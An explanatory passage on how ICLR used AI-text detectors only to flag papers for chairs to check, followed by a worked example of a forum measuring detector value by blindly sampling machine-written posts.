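ICLR also used detectors to pick out papers for chairs to check. Because detectors can be wrong, it said it would act against a paper only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Readers mark down text that they think a machine wrote, so a chair who has seen a high score may look for reasons to dislike a paper. Under this rule, the chair must still point to a fault that the author can answer.

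ICLR doesn't report how many of the flagged reviews its chairs then judged to be poor. That figure and the same figure for unflagged reviews would have shown how much the detectors helped.

A forum could find this out by having volunteers assess a random sample of machine-written posts without seeing the detector's scores. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 monthly posts are machine-written, and volunteers have time to assess 600. If a perfect detector lets them read only the 600 human-written posts, they find 240 good ones. If they instead spend a tenth of their time on 60 randomly chosen machine-written posts, they would find about six good ones there and 216 among the 540 human-written posts they still have time for. That makes about 222 altogether, a modest loss of about 18 good posts.

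The forum would lose 18 good posts but learn roughly how often machine-written posts are worth reading. If the volunteers found 24 good posts in the sample of 60 instead of six, the machine-written posts would be as good as the human ones, and the moderators should stop using the score to decide what to read.
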